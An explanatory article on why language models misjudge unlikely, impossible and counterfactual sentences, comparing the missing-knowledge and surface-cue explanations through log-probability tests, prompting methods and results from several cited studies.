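# Why language models fail on counterfactual and implausible scenarios: missing world knowledge or reliance on surface plausibility

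## The failure and its two explanations

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Such models run chat assistants and write software. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but they go wrong where the right answer is unusual, contradicts a common fact or breaks a familiar pattern. For example, "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is unlikely but possible. Replacing "explorer" with "brake" makes the sentence impossible, because a brake cannot give anybody anything. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested rated the impossible sentence as the likelier one in at least half of 154 English sentence pairs of this kind.

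Researchers offer two main explanations for the failure. The model may lack the knowledge that the brakes cannot work, or it may have that knowledge but still favour "brake" because brakes are associated with cars. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, lists causes of both kinds without choosing between them. Some researchers it cites attribute failures to a training method that favours completing statistical patterns, and others to the fact that models learn from text alone, with no experience of acting in the world.

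### What prediction rewards

In the first stage of training, developers feed the model text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They then adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A base model has gone through only this stage, and Michaelov and colleagues tested only base models. Developers train most models in public use further, first on instructions paired with good responses, and then by rewarding responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. A reasoning model has learned, in this later training, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Parametric knowledge is what a model stores in its weights, as opposed to the information in its prompt.

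The probabilities allow researchers to test a model without asking it anything. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given the words before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

log P(w₁, …, wₙ) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

This is the log-probability score, and a higher score means the text is more likely under the model. The explorer and brake sentences form a minimal pair, meaning two items that differ in one small edit that should change the answer. Everything before the last word is the same in both, so those terms cancel, and the difference in score depends only on the last word and the full stop after it. Suppose a model gave "explorer" a probability of 1 in 100,000 in that place and "brake" 1 in 50,000 (the figures are invented). If the full stop were equally likely after both, the brake sentence would score higher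 by log 2, or about 0.69.

Training a model to predict words favours building world knowledge, which is what a system knows about how objects, people and events behave, as opposed to which words tend to occur together. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) discusses a sentence in which Donna uses shampoo to wash her filthy ___. Anyone who knows how washing with shampoo goes will expect "hair" there and not "car", and a model with the same knowledge would predict better.

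But "shampoo" and "hair" also often occur together in text. A model that had learned only this association would fill the gap just as well, and training would reward it just as much. Semantic relatedness is how closely a word's meaning is associated with the words around it, whether or not the sentence makes sense. It is usually a good guide because writers tend to stay on their subject. Relatedness is one example of a surface cue, a feature of the wording that often goes with the right answer but does not determine it. Word frequency and conspicuous numbers are others. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows the chat assistants Gemini and DeepSeek advising a user to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance favours walking, but the user needs to bring the car.

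Some evidence suggests that models learn word associations more readily than facts when they are trained on new material. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained further on plain narrative text tended to learn which words occur together rather than the factual link between them. This was enough to answer simple questions but not to reason with the fact. Training on text that only implied the link worked better, because the models could not reproduce the link from word co-occurrence. These experiments covered only the further training of existing models, so they do not establish whether the same happens during initial training, which is far larger.

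### Plausible in the world and frequent in text

An event's plausibility is how likely or sensible it is in the world, given its context. Typicality is how usual an event is among events that can happen. An event can be plausible but atypical, as in an example that Michaelov and colleagues take from an older psychological study. Marissa forgets to bring her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with leaves. Hardly anybody does this, but it is reasonable in context, and participants rated it as clearly more sensible than filling the sweater with water.

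How often people write about an event also differs from how plausible the event is. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example that a person breathing is more plausible than a person dying, but dying is more likely to appear in a text because people seldom have a reason to report that somebody breathed. This discrepancy, usually called reporting bias, makes text frequency an uneven guide to the world. Porada cites a study by Keller and Lapata in which the frequency of word pairs on the web agreed moderately well with human judgements of plausibility for common pairs (a rank correlation of 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). For rare pairs, the correlation was close to zero. Unusual scenarios consist largely of rare pairs, so text frequency is least helpful for the scenarios on which language models fail.

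A log-probability score has the same problem. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the first stage of training estimates the distribution of text, and that even a perfect estimate of what people write would not be an estimate of what happens. For instance, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people writing about a yellow banana leave out its colour. A model could therefore store the correct colour of bananas and still give "green" a high probability as the next word.

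This calls for care in using such scores, but it hardly justifies discarding them. Kauf and colleagues found that the scores reflect both the plausibility of the event and surface features of the sentence. Reporting bias is also a poor explanation for the parking ticket example, because written text doesn't describe brakes issuing tickets either.

### The explanations stated

According to the missing-knowledge explanation, the model does not represent the relevant physical or social fact, such as the fact that only someone who can act can issue a ticket. According to the surface-reliance explanation, the fact is available in the model, but an association with the usual answer determines the output.

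*BrainBench* (2026), a test made up of brainteasers, argues for surface reliance. It claims that models know a car must be present at a car wash but fail to activate that knowledge in context. It bases this claim on the pattern of errors. Models did worst on questions whose most obvious answer would be right in most similar-sounding situations, and they averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement. This pattern fits surface reliance well, but it would look similar if the models lacked the fact and fell back on the usual answer.

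Surface reliance can also be partial. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance to the car wash and found that the unstated requirement pushed models towards recommending driving, but a short distance could still outweigh it.

A model can also lack a fact and follow a surface cue at the same time. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) had three older models complete statements about invented people, whose names came from a name generator, so the models cannot have memorised anything about them. The models still completed thousands of the statements confidently, meaning that the same answer was among a model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of a statement. The form of a name can be enough to produce such an answer, as when a model predicts South Korean citizenship for "Kye Ji-Su".

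The two explanations exclude each other for any single fact, because the fact is either available to the model or not. But a gap in knowledge and the influence of an association can both contribute to one failure. Showing surface reliance therefore requires evidence that the fact was available and that an association decided the answer, and an answer that follows a cue is evidence only about the association.

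A further possibility is that a model may have the fact but be unable to combine it with information in the prompt. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) asks which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about causes whose premises also contradicted stored facts.

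The failure may instead come from the format of the test. Wagner and Abend compare the bare prompt "The keys to the cabinet" with a question that quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow. After the bare prompt, a model should give "are" roughly the probability it has there in written English. If "are" is the most common continuation, the model should give it a probability close to 1 when answering the question, because it is the best answer. The same knowledge therefore produces two different probabilities. Even within one format, a model that gives a high probability to a coin landing heads may split it between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so a test that counts only the single word will understate it.

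### Unlikely, impossible and assumed

Michaelov and colleagues object that tests of world knowledge often mix wrong options that are impossible with ones that are merely less typical. The distinction matters because a model should respond differently to each, and differently again when a prompt asks it to suppose something false.

An unlikely, or improbable, event can happen in this world but rarely does. Examples are the explorer with the parking tickets and driving a car 50 metres, which is the right thing to do when the destination is a car wash. The model should treat such an event as possible and choose it when the context calls for it.

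An impossible event cannot happen, so the model should rank it below any event that can. A finer division uses "impossible" for events that break a law of nature and "inconceivable" for events that violate the basic requirements of the words' meaning. Michaelov and colleagues call the brake giving a ticket impossible, but under the finer division it is inconceivable, because giving a ticket requires a giver who can act.

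A counterfactual premise is a false statement that the prompt tells the model to assume, such as "Paris is in Italy." The model has to reason from the statement rather than reject it.

A model that always chose the more familiar option would correctly reject an impossible event when the alternative was ordinary. It would fail when the only possible option was unlikely or when the premise was counterfactual. Good results on one kind of scenario are therefore weak evidence about performance on the others.

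### Why the answer matters in practice

If a model lacks a fact, developers have to supply it through new training data or a larger model that retains more of the data. More of the same data does little to help if the model already has the fact. Developers then need to change how the model uses what it has stored, either by training it further after pretraining or by letting it reason before it answers.

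Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for factual questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, and point out that accuracy scores do not distinguish the two conditions. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction (for example, naming the band given the club where it first played, instead of the club given the band). GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", or producing intermediate steps before answering. With thinking, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know without it.

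For facts of this kind, then, the leading models fail far more because of poor access than because of missing knowledge. The size of the gap is partly due to the definitions, since a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. The finding may not extend to facts that are rarely written down. Wikipedia states who played where, but hardly any text states that brakes cannot write parking tickets, so a model may have stored nearly all facts of the first kind and far fewer of the second. Failure to recall a fact also does not necessarily mean that an association has overridden it.

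The remedies for the two problems also overlap somewhat. In the experiments on co-occurrence and factual association, a different kind of training text helped models learn the factual link and not just which words occur together. New data can therefore remedy surface reliance too, provided that the text cannot be predicted from word patterns alone.

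## What right and wrong answers can show about knowledge

A model's answers are usually the only evidence of whether it knows a fact. Many researchers infer from a wrong answer that the model does not know the fact. Others find that the model answers correctly with a little help and infer that it already knew the fact. Each inference depends on a premise that is often false.

### From failure to ignorance

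Set out in full, the argument from failure is:

1. The model gives a wrong answer to a question that depends on a certain fact.
2. If the model knew the fact, it would give the right answer.
3. Therefore, the model does not know the fact.

A correct answer can be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), which introduces a test of basic physical and social knowledge, gives an example from its own items. A cooler is inside a car, and a person called Chao cannot see the cooler. The key treats this as plausible, as it would be for most things inside most containers. But coolers are large and cars have windows, so a model could lose marks for taking these facts into account.

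The claim that a model with the fact would answer correctly is weaker still, because it assumes that the test requires only that knowledge. Cognitive scientists avoid this assumption by separating competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

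Psychologists can distinguish missing knowledge from an obstacle to showing it by removing the obstacle. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers showed them puppet shows, which don't require hand control, they stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract for it, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone considers this a safer basis for concluding that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

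Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for auxiliary task demands in tests of language models. These are challenges that a test imposes but that are unrelated to the ability under study. They differ from difficulty in that turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems changes its task demands, whereas using larger numbers makes it more difficult. A model asked "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" must interpret the question as well as predict the word. Reading the word's probability directly from the model removes the need to interpret a question.

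Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights, measuring each ability with a high-demand method and a low-demand one. For number analogies and trick problems, they compared the answers a model wrote itself with its preference among fixed options. For word prediction and grammar, they compared its answers to a prompted question with the probabilities it assigned to the words or sentences themselves. Models generally did better with the low-demand method, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This difference in the gap was statistically significant for every ability except the trick problems. A failure is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge when the model is small.

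The trick problems are the most relevant to surface cues. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The quick answer for the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. Multiple choice makes the format easier, but the quick answer is still among the options, and the larger models strongly preferred such intuitive answers. A simpler format can therefore reveal knowledge that a difficult one would miss, but a surface cue can still determine the answer.

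A model may also fail because it misunderstands the task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis discuss a memory test in which the model must say whether each item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Other researchers had interpreted the decline in GPT-3.5's scores at longer intervals as evidence of limited working memory. Hu and Lewis object that when a model does poorly on such tests, it is often unclear whether it lacks the ability or has misunderstood the instructions.

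### Sentence scores and direct questions

If prompts add demands, log-probability scores might measure knowledge better. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) found that models' answers to questions about language were generally worse than judgements taken directly from their probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant linguistic knowledge.

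*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues, 2024) compared models' log-probability scores with their answers to four different prompts about plausibility. The study tested Mistral, Falcon and MPT models with 7 billion weights each, in both a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. One set of minimal pairs swapped a person and a thing ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"), another swapped two people ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny"), and a third changed the object, as in an actor winning an award or a battle.

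The scores favoured the plausible sentence in 93–97% of the person-and-thing pairs, 91–93% of the changed-object pairs and 71–82% of the pairs with two people. Human ratings reached 100%, 99% and 95%. Results from prompts varied far more. Falcon and MPT performed at chance, the level expected from guessing, on every prompt. Mistral's results on the pairs with two people depended heavily on the wording:

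| Method | Base | Instruction-trained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability score | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Yes or no, with a definition of "plausible" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rate each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes or no, both sentences must be right | 14% | 46% | 25% |

The base model's score of 14% on the last prompt is a sign that it preferred one answer, since even-handed guessing would score higher. A model that ignored the sentences and gave one of the two answers 83% of the time would score about 14%, because it would rarely say "yes" to one sentence and "no" to the other. Anybody who had used only this prompt would have wrongly concluded that the base model knew nothing about who tutors whom.

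A model can pass the award item by log-probability just by associating "actor" with "award", as with "shampoo" and "hair". The swapped pairs are better evidence of what a model knows because both sentences contain the same words. The models did worst on the swaps between two people.

The *EWoK* experiments gave a similar result for 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Scoring models by log-probability worked better than prompting them in nearly all cases, even though each prompt included two worked examples. Many models gave the same rating to every item, and the scoring rule gave half marks for this. Without the half marks, the best result on the rating task fell to 59%, and MPT's fell to 2%.

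These results do not carry over to all newer models. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) compared log-probability scores with yes-or-no prompts on minimal pairs that test grammar. Google's instruction-trained Gemma 4 31B was right on 58.9% of pairs by log-probability and 88.3% by prompt. Instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B also did better when prompted, by 9 and 12 percentage points. White and Arase suggest that after instruction training, the probability of a bare sentence may partly reflect how well it fits a dialogue. Results for smaller models varied. The base version of Gemma 4 E4B scored 77.3% by log-probability but 52.9% by prompt.

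Log-probability scores had an advantage for the models of 2024, but this has reversed for at least some large instruction-trained models. It is unclear how far the reversal extends to plausibility, because grammar and plausibility affect the scores differently. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found the scores more sensitive to plausibility than a classifier trained to detect grammaticality from a model's internal states. Either way, if a model does poorly by one method and well by the other, the poor result is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

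### From success with help to knowledge

Concern about hidden knowledge can lead to the opposite error. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, warn both against dismissing a capacity because a model does not show it in a human way and against reading human traits into its output too easily. The argument from success with help runs:

1. The model answers wrongly on its own but correctly with help, such as a hint or time to reason.
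2. The help did not supply the answer.
3. If the help did not supply the answer, the model already knew the relevant fact.
4. Therefore, the model knew the fact when it failed.

A follow-up prompt can lead a model to the right answer without stating it. Telling the model that the car has to be at the car wash supplies the missing fact. "Don't forget the car" is less explicit, but it could make "drive" a more likely answer even without knowledge of why the car matters. "Are you sure?" contains no information about cars, yet on a question with two options, a model that always switches its answer when asked this will correct every wrong answer. Researchers who challenge only wrong answers won't discover that the model also switches away from right ones.

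A model can also work out something during its reasoning that it had not stored. For example, it may have no stored fact about brakes and parking tickets but infer from other facts that a brake cannot issue one. Developers would then have little reason to add the missing fact to the training data, but it would be inaccurate to say that the model had known it. The written reasoning does not reliably show whether the model recalled a fact or inferred it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study of openly available reasoning models in which 30–60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares the steps to words a person mumbles to jog their memory. If he is right, success after reasoning is fairly good evidence that the model had stored something relevant, but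 he offers the comparison only as a working hypothesis.

A right answer also doesn't guarantee that the model used the ability being tested. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two tests of logical reasoning when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. In their own experiments, models read a shuffled list of statements about who stands in front of whom and then had to compare the people at the two ends of the row. On rows of up to 1,024 people, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 77.1% of the time without reasoning and 99.9% with a high level of reasoning. But the task allows a shortcut, because the question is always about the two ends. If Amy is one of the two people being compared, a single statement that puts her in front of somebody is enough to show that she is at the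 front.

In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored 94% on the original wording but 65% when some statements of the form "Amy is in front of Bob" were changed to the equivalent "Bob is behind Amy". Jiang and Zhai conclude that success supports a claim of competence only over the range tested, and that the cause of a failure cannot be inferred from the failure alone. A model can also fail when the prompt supplies the information it needs. With invented words for directions, accuracy on the reworded lists was only 54.6%, although the prompt explained how the words related to each other.

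### An illustrative model of two-choice tests

A small mathematical model illustrates what accuracy can establish, though it does not describe how language models work internally. Suppose each item offers two options, one of which sounds more plausible. On matching items, the plausible-sounding option is right, as when somebody must decide whether to walk or drive to a kiosk 50 metres away for a newspaper. On lure items, it is wrong, as when the destination is a car wash.

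With probability k, the language model answers from knowledge and is right. Otherwise, it picks the plausible-sounding option with probability h. An h of 0.5 means unbiased guessing, and an h of 1 means that the model always follows the cue when it is not answering from knowledge. The accuracies are:

A(matching) = k + (1 − k)h

A(lure) = k + (1 − k)(1 − h)

Adding them removes h, because h and 1 − h sum to 1:

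A(matching) + A(lure) = 2k + (1 − k) = 1 + k

So k equals the two accuracies added together, minus 1. Putting k back into the first equation gives h = (A(matching) − k)/(1 − k), unless k is 1 and the model never guesses. Some invented results show how this works:

| Matching items | Lure items | k | h | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 0.5 | 0.9 | Half from knowledge, strong bias otherwise |
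| 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Half from knowledge, no bias |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | Unbiased ignorance |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.9 | Ignorance with a strong bias |

The top two rows have the same average, 75%, although one model has a strong bias and the other has none. A test made only of lure items would also be misleading, because the model in the top row would score 55%, close to guessing, even though half its answers come from knowledge.

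Accuracy below 50% on lure items proves a bias towards the plausible-sounding option, provided that there are enough items to rule out bad luck. Without that bias, guesses would be right at least half the time, and knowledge could only raise the accuracy further. But below-chance accuracy does not prove hidden knowledge of the right answers, because a model can consistently miss them just by following the cue, as the model with 90% and 10% accuracy does.

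The parking ticket pairs of Michaelov and colleagues are lure items in this sense, because the related word always makes the sentence impossible. Scores at or below chance on these pairs are good evidence that models favour related words. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may be relying on such cues rather than on world knowledge. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that the models had the relevant knowledge and the cue outweighed it.

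Jiang and Zhai's results can be used to estimate k and h when the cue is a habit of saying "yes". When their lists used "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them, and its accuracy was 70.9%. If every answer was a clear yes or no, it was right on about 99% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 43% of the others, which gives a k of about 0.42 and an h of about 0.98. When the lists used "in front of" and "behind" instead, accuracy on the same underlying orders was 93.1%, and k was 0.86. The ordering rule is the same in both versions, so k seems to measure how often knowledge decides the answer in a particular test, and it can greatly understate what the model has stored.

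The most important assumption in the illustration is that knowledge is equally available on both kinds of item. It is not equally available under the surface-reliance explanation, because the lure overrides knowledge that the model would otherwise use. Let K be the share of items for which the model has the fact, and let o be the probability that a lure overrides it. Accuracy on matching items is then K + (1 − K)h, and accuracy on lure items is K(1 − o) + (1 − K)(1 − h). Adding the two and subtracting 1 now gives K(1 − o), which is the share of lure items on which the model has the fact and uses it to answer.

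Suppose a model has learned none of the relevant facts and guesses the plausible answer 90% of the time (h = 0.9). It scores 90% on items where the plausible answer is right and 10% on items where it is wrong. A model that has learned half the facts gets the same scores if it always picks the plausible answer when a fact it has learned contradicts it, and guesses the plausible answer 80% of the time when it has not learned the fact (h = 0.8). More testing on these two kinds of item would not show which model lacks the knowledge and which has some but does not use it.

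The illustration also assumes that h is the same for both kinds of item, that the answer key is right and that the model holds no false beliefs. If the two accuracies add up to less than 100%, k is negative, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Small tests add uncertainty. With 100 items of each kind and accuracies of 95% and 55%, k would be uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction.

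### Evidence that a cue overrode knowledge

Evidence that the model had the fact has to come from outside the lure items. The simplest method is to ask about the fact in a separate conversation, without the lure: "Does a car have to be at the car wash for the machine to wash it?" A model biased towards "yes" would also get this right, so the researcher should also ask questions of the same form whose answer is "no", such as whether a car has to be at the bookshop for its owner to buy a book. Even then, the question mentions the fact, and recognising a fact may be easier than recalling it unprompted.

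A neutral hint, such as "Think about what the errand involves before you answer", avoids this problem because it prompts the model to consider the situation without naming the fact or favouring an option. Researchers have to give the same hint on matching items as well. If the hint only removes the bias, lowering h from 0.9 to 0.5, the model that scored 95% on matching items and 55% on lure items would score 75% on both. The 20-point rise on lure items might look like recovered knowledge, but k would still be 0.5. If the hint brings overridden knowledge into use, accuracy on lure items should rise by more than accuracy on matching items falls.

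Researchers can also look inside the model, for instance by training a classifier to read the fact from the model's internal states when its output is wrong. But the classifier may work out the fact itself instead of finding it in the model. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss this concern for a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers also edited the board position they had found inside that model, and its predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

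## Improbable and impossible events in sentence probabilities

Researchers can use log-probability scores to test whether a base model distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. The model passes an item if it gives the sentence about the possible event the higher score. Models score nearly perfectly on some of these tests and worse than chance on others, and much of the difference comes from how researchers chose the words.

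### Four categories of event

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, illustrate four categories of event with ways of chilling a drink:

| Category | Drink chilled with | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Ice | Possible and commonplace |
| Improbable | Snow | Possible but not commonplace |
| Impossible | Fire | Breaks a law of nature |
| Inconceivable | Yesterday | Breaks the basic requirements of the words' meaning |

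Fire could chill a drink only in a world with different physics, but we can imagine such a world. Even different physics wouldn't let someone chill a drink with yesterday, because a day isn't something anyone can use on a drink. Linguists call a verb's requirements for its participants selectional restrictions. For example, many verbs require a participant that can act, and a sentence that puts an inanimate object in that role contains an animacy violation.

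Under this division, a laptop buying a teacher is inconceivable, but Kauf and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues call such events impossible. Neither group tested events like chilling a drink with fire, so their results on "impossible" events are about inconceivable ones, the bottom row of the table.

### The same words in a different order

Kauf and colleagues scored 1,215 sentence pairs with five models dating from 2018 (BERT) to 2023 (MPT). They also asked people to rate how plausible each sentence was, and counted a pair as correct if their average rating was higher for the plausible version.

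| Change | Example | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and thing swapped | The laptop bought the teacher | 93–98% | 100% |
| Object replaced | The actor won the battle | 86–93% | 99% |
| Two people swapped, small set | The criminal is arresting the cop | 79–89% | 100% |
| Two people swapped, main set | The boy tutored the nanny | 74–84% | 95% |

The events in the top row are mostly impossible, while those in the other rows are only unlikely. A boy could tutor a nanny, for example. The models were therefore almost perfect at rejecting impossible events but noticeably worse at rejecting unlikely ones, even in the small set that includes arrests, where people found every pair easy.

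Fairly simple word statistics can produce much of the result in the top row. Kauf and colleagues included a baseline that scored a sentence only by how strongly its verb is associated with its subject and object in a large body of text, and it was right on 66% of the pairs with a person and a thing. A more elaborate baseline, which also represented the usual participants in each event, reached 90%. On the main set of pairs with two people, the best baseline scored 62% and the others were at chance. The lower scores in the bottom row are therefore better evidence of world knowledge than the near-perfect scores in the top row, because simple word associations explain less of them.

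Word frequency can't explain a difference in score between two sentences made of the same words, but it clearly affected the scores of individual sentences. In MPT and two of the other models, more frequent nouns raised a sentence's score, although by less than plausibility did. Frequency had no detectable effect on people's ratings.

The models' scores also depended far more on word choice than on who did what to whom. If a sentence had a high score, its reversed version usually did too (correlations of 0.57 to 0.95). People's ratings were negatively correlated (−0.29) for pairs in which the reversed event was impossible. Replacing words with near-synonyms also changed the models' scores considerably. People rated pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), but the models' scores for such pairs had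 correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. This is not in itself a failure of knowledge, because a model that predicts text well has to give "purchased" a lower probability than "bought" if people write it less often.

### Possibility against relatedness

A model could prefer a sentence about a teacher buying a laptop because the event is possible or because it is typical. Michaelov and colleagues note that in earlier tests of this kind, the best option was always a typical event. They asked what happens when the possible event is unusual, and when the impossible event involves a word that fits the topic.

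For this they took sentences from two psychological experiments, one in English and one in Mandarin. An English item begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

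Three yes-or-no properties would give eight combinations, but only five occur, because an impossible event cannot be typical and the typical words were all related to their contexts.

The cues agree for some pairs of endings and conflict for others. Possibility, typicality and relatedness all favour "doctor" over "stamp". Relatedness doesn't distinguish "patient" from "medication", because both words suit a sentence about disease. Relatedness wrongly favours "medication" over "guest", and the model has to rank "guest" higher because a guest can discover things and medication cannot.

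Michaelov and colleagues ran these comparisons on base models from ten families, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights. (The text of the paper counts 35 models, but its table of English results lists 40.) Each English comparison used 154 sentence pairs. In the results below, the words from the example stand for all the words of the same type:

| Possible word | Impossible word | Llama 3.1 8B | All models |
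|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 98.1% | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 97.4% | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 79.4% | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 79.4% | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 31.0% | 16.8–42.6% |

In the top row, the models succeed, as Kauf and colleagues found. Accuracy falls when the possible event is atypical, and falls further when the impossible word is the related one. In the bottom row, every model scored below chance, and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored lowest.

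The middle rows matter just as much for choosing between the two explanations. When both words were related, or neither was, the models preferred the possible one in roughly 70–85% of pairs. Their predictions therefore tend to favour people over objects as discoverers of cures, even when the person is an unlikely discoverer.

Relatedness also reversed this preference in many items. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the possible word ("guest") above the unrelated object ("stamp") in 79.4% of items and the related object ("medication") above the possible word in 69.0%. Those shares add up to 148.4%, so both rankings must have held in at least 48.4% of items. The same calculation gives at least 36.8% for every model in the table. Surface reliance predicts this ordering, but complete ignorance about who can discover a cure predicts it only if something else about the words, such as their frequency, made "guest"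 beat "stamp".

An earlier experiment by Michaelov and Bergen compared related and unrelated words when neither made sense in the sentence. After a story about visiting an art museum, people and models read that somebody had been waiting in a long ___. Models gave "painting" a higher probability than "toothbrush", and studies of people's reading have found a similar preference. So a word's relatedness to the story can raise its probability without making the event any more possible.

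The Mandarin results are harder to interpret. In these items the verb varied, so that a top student solved, hung, baffled or restrained a maths problem. With 57 pairs per comparison, the 25 models trained on Mandarin preferred the possible but odd verb ("hung") to the related impossible one ("baffled") in 22.4–50.0% of pairs, much as in English. But they preferred "hung" to the unrelated impossible verb ("restrained") in only 55% of pairs on average. Models that can barely separate the two without a misleading cue may not know the difference, so their failures with the cue are poor evidence that it overrode such knowledge. The items could also be flawed, because the original Mandarin study does not report checking their plausibility with readers, as the English one did.

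### How much of the effect is word frequency

Unlike the laptop and the teacher, the guest and the medication appear in different sentences, so their frequencies do not cancel out. If the related impossible words were also more common, frequency rather than relatedness could explain most of the result.

Michaelov and colleagues addressed this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. It used the frequency, relatedness and typicality of both words to predict whether a model would get an English pair right. The relatedness figures came from latent semantic analysis, which compares words by the texts they occur in, and typicality came from people's ratings. All six factors had the expected effect. A model was more likely to be right if the possible word was frequent, related or typical, and less likely if the impossible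 word was.

To see how much each factor mattered, they removed it and measured how much worse the regression fitted the results. A larger value means a greater loss of fit:

| Factor | Possible word | Impossible word |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 394 | 303 |
| Relatedness | 176 | 198 |
| Typicality | 129 | 127 |

Every value is far larger than chance would produce, so relatedness had an effect that frequency does not explain. But frequency improved the fit the most, and Michaelov and colleagues call it a possible confound for later work to study. Frequency is also a surface cue, so a model influenced by it is still relying on surface cues. However, its influence means that accuracies such as 31% cannot measure the effect of relatedness alone.

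The two cues are hard to separate because a measure of relatedness can also reflect word frequency. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.67–0.69 between word frequency and one measure of how similar a word is to its context. A possible reason is that rare words occur in fewer contexts, so the measure has less data for them. A second measure, derived from Wikipedia, behaved differently. It is unclear how much this problem affects latent semantic analysis.

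### Size and training

If the models failed because they had not yet learned enough about the world, more training and more weights should help. Michaelov and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They used ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, at 20 points in training. The results for the model with 6.9 billion weights are typical:

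| Comparison | Untrained | 1,000 steps | 16,000 steps | 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor over medication | 44.5% | 57.4% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| guest over stamp | 46.5% | 61.9% | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| guest over medication | 46.5% | 41.9% | 29.0% | 28.4% |

During training, the model came to assign a higher probability to the guest than to the stamp, but also a higher probability to the medication than to the guest. No size of Pythia rose above chance on the guest–medication comparison at any stage of training, beyond the noise of an untrained model. If the failure came from missing knowledge that text gradually supplies, accuracy would have risen in all three rows. The pattern is easier to explain if training teaches both who can discover a cure and which words belong with diseases, and the second influences the prediction more.

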